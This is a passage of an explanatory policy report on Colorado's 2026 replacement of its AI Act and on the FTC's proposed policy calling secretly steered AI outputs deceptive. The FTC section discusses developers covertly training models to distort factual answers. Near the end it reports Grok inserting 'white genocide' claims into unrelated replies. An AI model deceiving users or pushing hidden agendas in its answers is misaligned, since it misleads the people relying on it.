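Polis had convened a working group on AI policy in the fall of 2025, after the special session failed to produce a rewrite, and the group published a draft in March 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* noted that the draft used terms from data privacy law and replaced the "substantial factor" test with a stricter one. Rodriguez told Axios Denver that month that the group had "kept the framework", the local site Rocky Mountain Voice reported. The final version, however, removed much of the 2024 law.

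Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The sponsors included Rodriguez, several Republican senators and Titone, who had taken her name off the 2025 delay bill in protest.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data to produce an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The new law covers the same areas as the old one, except legal services.

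| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Gone |
| Risk-management program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Gone |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Gone |
| Diversity exclusion | Included | Gone |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, limits, training data, bias risks and tests | Uses, limits, categories of training data, known risks, instructions |
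| Notice before a decision | Notice to the applicant describing the system | Prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
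| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The online lender in the earlier example no longer has to do most of the preparatory work, including assessing its credit model and checking it every year for discrimination. It must still tell applicants that it uses the model, and explain the model's role if it refuses a loan. An applicant whose file contains someone else's debt can have the debt removed but has no right to a different score. Where human review is commercially reasonable, the reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the model's output.

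A small lender may be worse off in one respect, because the new law has no exemption based on size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It does exempt hospitals and others covered by federal health privacy law from most of its duties, except in employment, and it treats insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms as compliant.

Older statutes still govern discrimination itself, but the new law changes who may have to pay for it. A rejected applicant who sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law can now seek damages from the developer as well as the deployer, and the court divides fault between them. For example, if the court awards $100,000 and finds a lender (the deployer) 70% at fault, the lender owes $70,000 and the developer owes $30,000. The law creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the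 developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, though both can buy insurance.

The repeal of the 2024 act, which Colorado enacted in May as part of SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the rest of the new law apart from a few provisions, mainly on rulemaking. Read literally, this left the 2024 act's duties on the books from 30 June, with the court order preventing the state from enforcing them. The usual statement that the act was repealed before it took effect is therefore slightly inaccurate. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) fits this reading, since in August it still relied on a section "as enacted by SB24-205" for part of its authority. In practice, Colorado has treated the 2024 act as defunct.

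### Whether federal pressure caused the change

Most of the evidence suggests that Colorado replaced the law for reasons within the state rather than because of the lawsuit. Legislators did introduce the replacement four days after the court paused enforcement, and it removes both features that the Justice Department challenged.

The working group published its draft before xAI sued. The draft's definition of ADMT and its "materially influence" standard appear nearly word for word in the final law. Polis had objected since 2024 to regulating results without regard to intent. The diversity exclusion qualified the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so it had no purpose once legislators dropped that duty. The 2025 deal had collapsed because technology companies refused joint and several liability. The new rule on dividing fault settled that dispute, in which the federal government was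 not involved.

The court order removed the threat of enforcement on 30 June, so it did not force legislators to act. They could have postponed the law again, as they had the previous August.

Federal pressure probably made the repeal easier to pass but had little influence on what replaced the old act. The executive order came before the working group's draft, and its threat to broadband money gave Colorado a reason to drop the one law that Trump had named. The lawsuit also gave the old act's defenders less reason to block a compromise, since they might have lost the act in court anyway.

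### The rules for the new law

The new law requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's department filed its first draft on 11 August, with two alternative tests for when an output materially influences a decision. Both tests presumed influence in some circumstances and let the company rebut the presumption. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that one of the tests, Standard 2, would make it easier for companies to avoid being covered by the law. The department had promised a revised draft by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It released the draft on 6 October and chose Standard 2.

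The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed that choice but still thought the test too broad. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that the draft presumes influence whenever a decision-maker reviews an output about a person and then reaches a consistent result. A loan officer who independently agrees with an accurate model would trigger the presumption, so it confuses correlation with causation. This is a fair criticism of the presumption as a measure of influence. But only the lender knows how its officer reached the decision, which is a good reason to make the lender produce the evidence. The draft accepts, for instance, evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

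The Chamber also opposes a requirement to name the sources of personal data, such as particular data brokers. It argues that the statute calls only for categories, but the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately. The Chamber has a stronger objection to the draft's presumption that a deployer knows its vendor's sources, because the statute limits this disclosure to what the deployer receives from the developer. The Chamber also describes the statutory standard for human review as review by a trained person with authority to override the decision, which omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

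Consumer groups wanted tighter rules. At the public hearing on 26 October, Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The choice of Standard 2 gives this concern some support, because the law no longer covers a company that documents enough independent human judgment. The legislature also provided little for enforcement. It appropriated $46,190 and assumed that the department would need less than half an additional full-time employee.

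Businesses were just as worried about how little time they would have to comply. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups criticized the tight schedule. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and the Chamber objected that such a statement is not binding. The April court order gives companies firmer protection for now, although it is uncertain how long that protection will last.

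As of early December, no final rules have been reported. The law's duties begin on 1 January whether or not the attorney general finishes the rules in time. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) described the start as conditional on the rules, but the statute contains no such condition. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to request its injunction. The company would need new arguments, because the law now requires disclosure and review but no longer imposes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It could adapt its speech, commerce and vagueness claims more easily than the equal protection claim that the Justice Department joined.

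Polis and Weiser will both have reached their term limits by then, and the winners of November's elections will replace them in January. Because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, the next attorney general will automatically become the defendant and be bound by the ban on enforcement. Weiser's promise of lenient enforcement does not bind his successor.

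## The Federal Trade Commission's argument that altered outputs deceive consumers

The executive order also directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to issue a policy statement within 90 days. The statement was to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Section 5 of the act, the relevant part, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The order assumed that a state could make a company deceive its customers by requiring it to change what its model produces.

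The deadline passed on 11 March 2026 without a statement. On 1 July the FTC (2026) announced a proposal, which its commissioners had approved 2-0, and invited comments until 31 July. The Federal Register published it on 7 July as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). There was still no sign of a final version in early December.

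### The test for deception

Under the test for deception that the FTC set out in 1983, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Implied claims and half-truths count as deception, and misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, pointed out in its comment that the FTC does not have to prove that a company actually deceived anyone.

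The FTC had already applied this test to AI companies that exaggerated what their products could do. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) list cases including those of DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado, which misstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. In those cases the FTC compared a company's claims with its product's performance, whereas the proposal focuses more on the objectives a company designs into its model.

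### The FTC's argument

The FTC says AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It argues that consumers reasonably rely on this claim, so a company misleads them if it secretly designs its model to serve some other aim, a practice lawyers call output steering. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

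The FTC argues that a company worried about liability under state law could "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'", and hide this from customers. According to the FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), obeying a state law would be no defense. The FTC also argues that federal law impliedly preempts any conflicting state law, and that a law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

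The last step does not follow from the one before it. A company could respond to a state law by deceiving people, but that does not mean the law requires it to. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes this point, although it shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state rules.

The evidence about what consumers expect is also thin. The three digital rights groups note that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data. The marketing that the agency cites includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by TechFreedom, classes such slogans as puffery, meaning vague boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

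ICLE adds that the major AI companies warn users about mistakes. OpenAI, for instance, says accuracy "will never reach 100%". This reply to the FTC is weaker than it appears, because accepting that a chatbot may get a date wrong doesn't mean accepting that its developer might train it to do so.

### Errors, competing aims and disclosure

The FTC distinguishes errors from steering. It says hallucinations, the false statements that AI models sometimes produce, do not "in and of themselves" violate Section 5, because they result from technical limits rather than a decision to pursue some other aim. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general including Weiser, warned against exempting hallucinations so broadly. If developers learn how to prevent hallucinations, failing to do so may become a design choice.

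The FTC also accepts that a model may have to balance accuracy against clarity, brevity and other aims. The attorneys general point out that companies stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or from producing sexual images of children. These restrictions should pass the FTC's test, because reasonable users expect them and companies publish policies about them. The attorneys general argue that users likewise expect a product to comply with laws against discrimination.

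A company that steers its model can avoid deception by clearly disclosing that it prioritizes aims other than those its customers requested or would expect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure may not be buried in the terms of service and must dispel the idea that the system is designed to give the most accurate answer. The more surprising the aim, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

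### A hiring tool

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by predicted job performance. Fifty men and fifty women apply to one company, which interviews the top 20. The tool selects 14 men and 6 women. The vendor discovers that the tool penalizes gaps in work history, which lowers the scores of many women who took time off to care for children. The vendor removes the penalty for everyone, and the tool now selects 11 men and 9 women.

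If gaps in work history do not predict performance, the new ranking should be at least as accurate as the old one. If they predict it slightly, the employer might expect 14 of the 20 to perform well instead of 15.

The FTC overlooks the first possibility when it assumes that aims such as equity "necessitate" a loss of accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rightly objects to this assumption. The attorneys general make the opposite mistake when they say that none of these changes makes a model less accurate, since the earlier loan example showed that some do.

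Whether the vendor has deceived anyone depends on who the consumer is. The employer bought the tool, and Section 5 can protect organizations as well as individuals. For example, the FTC has acted against Evolv, which sold weapons scanners to schools. The expectations of recruiters who use the tool may also matter, since Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a disclosure may have to change the expectations of people other than the customer, such as employees. A job applicant has bought nothing and has probably never seen the vendor's advertising. She has a stronger complaint if the employer told her it ranked applicants only on predicted performance.

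Whether an altered output is deceptive also depends on what the vendor promised. A vendor that promised "the 20 people most likely to succeed" and secretly accepted a lower success rate may well have misled the employer about something material. But if the vendor sold the tool as a way to screen applicants lawfully, it might instead mislead the employer by leaving an unlawful gap in place.

The attorneys general make a similar argument about tools that reject qualified people because they belong to a protected group. They cite iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that screened out older applicants. An employer that could be liable for disparate impact might well prefer the adjusted ranking but would still want to know about the adjustment.

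The vendor would face a different problem if it added points to every woman's score. Federal employment law has banned adjusting employment test scores by sex or race since 1991, and it expressly overrides state laws that require unlawful employment practices. A court could probably strike down a state requirement to make such an adjustment without relying on Section 5.

### What disclosure does to the conflict

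The vendor could place a notice above every ranking, saying that it had changed the tool to reduce a gap between men and women and estimating how much less accurate the change made it. That should satisfy the FTC while letting the vendor keep the change it made to satisfy the state. The Colorado AI Act did not prohibit such a notice. The documentation that developers had to give their buyers already covered some of this information, although the FTC might have wanted it displayed more prominently.

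Courts find a conflict between state and federal law when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), for example, patients argued that state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels, but federal law barred the makers from changing the labels on their own. The hiring vendor, however, can obey both laws by disclosing the change. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

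The state law also does not appear to obstruct Section 5. That section is meant to prevent deception, and a vendor that openly explains its adjustment is not deceiving the employer.

The best reply on the FTC's behalf is that few vendors want to tell customers they gave up some accuracy, so a state that pushes vendors to narrow gaps between groups will in practice push some of them to hide the loss. But this is a reason to enforce Section 5 against those vendors, not to invalidate the state's law, just as state income taxes remain valid even though they tempt businesses to misstate their profits.

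A real conflict would arise if a state required companies to adjust outputs and also barred them from disclosing the adjustment or made them describe the adjusted output falsely. The FTC has not identified a law that does either.

The claim that obeying state law is no defense to a charge of deception still stands. The three digital rights groups accept it as obvious, and ICLE suggests it may be all the FTC meant. It would be useful guidance for companies but would leave state laws in force.

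### The proposal and Colorado's 2026 law

Polis had signed SB 26-189 almost seven weeks before the FTC announced its proposal, and by then the state could not enforce the 2024 act. The FTC knew the law had changed. Its summary mentions "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act", and the attorneys general note that the proposal acknowledges the repeal. Yet the announcement still said, in the present tense, that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

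The FTC's objection applies much less to the replacement law, because Colorado dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main pressure on companies to alter outputs. The documentation, notices and explanations that the new law requires give people more information about a system, which makes deception less likely. The right to human review can change a decision without altering the original score. The three digital rights groups wrote that it is "itself inaccurate" to describe the new law as requiring companies to suppress accuracy.

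The provision that exposes developers to damages in discrimination suits might still support a version of the FTC's argument, because it gives the hiring vendor a new reason to narrow gaps between groups. But federal disparate impact law puts similar pressure on employers and, through them, on vendors. If that pressure were enough to conflict with Section 5, Congress's own disparate impact law would conflict with it too.

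### The limits of a policy statement

Even with a better argument, a policy statement would have little legal force. It tells the public how an agency interprets the law, and courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. In 2010 a federal appeals court overturned a Federal Communications Commission order against the internet provider Comcast, partly because the agency had relied on a policy statement. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges have had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's interpretation.

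The FTC concedes that Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law. TechFreedom (2026) had pointed this out in a March letter, before the proposal appeared. The attorneys general contrast Section 5 with the federal law on cigarette advertising, which explicitly bars states from adding certain requirements. Implied preemption remains possible, but courts are reluctant to find it in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

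The FTC cites only one precedent on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). Michigan had required natural gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this requirement because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas sales. Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable control over the design of AI systems.

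A formal rule might not help the FTC much either. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have overridden state restrictions on optometrists, because Congress had not clearly given the commission power over states acting as lawmakers.

The proposal could still influence companies, because an FTC investigation is expensive and a vendor might drop an adjustment to avoid being investigated. The FTC could also sue a company for deception and let a court decide whether the theory is sound.

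The R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that varying state rules are a serious problem, but wants Congress to solve it with a national framework (*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026). The administration also seems to have seen the need for legislation, because the executive order separately asked for a proposed law to preempt conflicting state rules.

### Free speech and official judgments of accuracy

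R Street also opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech-policing" by the federal government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits the FTC with drawing attention to free speech problems in state laws but urges it to use Section 5 with restraint. ICLE's views on regulation are quite different from those of the three digital rights groups, but they all rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment protects the choices social media platforms make when they select and arrange posts. They argue that the First Amendment also protects the choices a company makes when it trains a chatbot.

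The digital rights groups compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers promise the truth, then requiring any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a warning. Most people would regard that as censorship.

The FTC has a partial answer, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the proposal covers only what companies claim about their models, not the models' outputs. On this reading, the FTC could act against a company that promised a neutral chatbot and secretly built a partisan one. That power comes from ordinary consumer protection law and is much narrower than a general power to correct biased answers.

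Even then, the FTC would need to show that the company had reduced accuracy, which is feasible for a hiring tool but much harder for a chatbot's account of a political dispute.

The required disclosure raises a similar problem. The government can generally make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A hiring vendor's notice about selection rates and test results would probably qualify, but a chatbot company's admission that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy would not, because the company may sincerely deny having done so. The three groups suggest that it would be easier to defend a requirement to publish a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

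Some supporters want the FTC to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) calls the FTC's proposal "an important step" and asks for labels on answers that rely heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. FDD says such media are overrepresented in answers about international conflicts because they publish a great deal for free. Users might well want to know when an answer relies on these outlets. But a developer that never chose to favor them has not steered its model, so FDD's request would weaken the FTC's distinction between design decisions and technical limits.

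Critics also doubt that the FTC would apply its policy evenly. The digital rights groups point to xAI's chatbot, Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. The groups wrote in July 2026 that the FTC had never investigated xAI over this or similar episodes. If xAI's explanation is right, the company may not have intended to steer Grok, but the episode is still much closer to the FTC's example of a distorted answer than anything the Colorado AI Act required.
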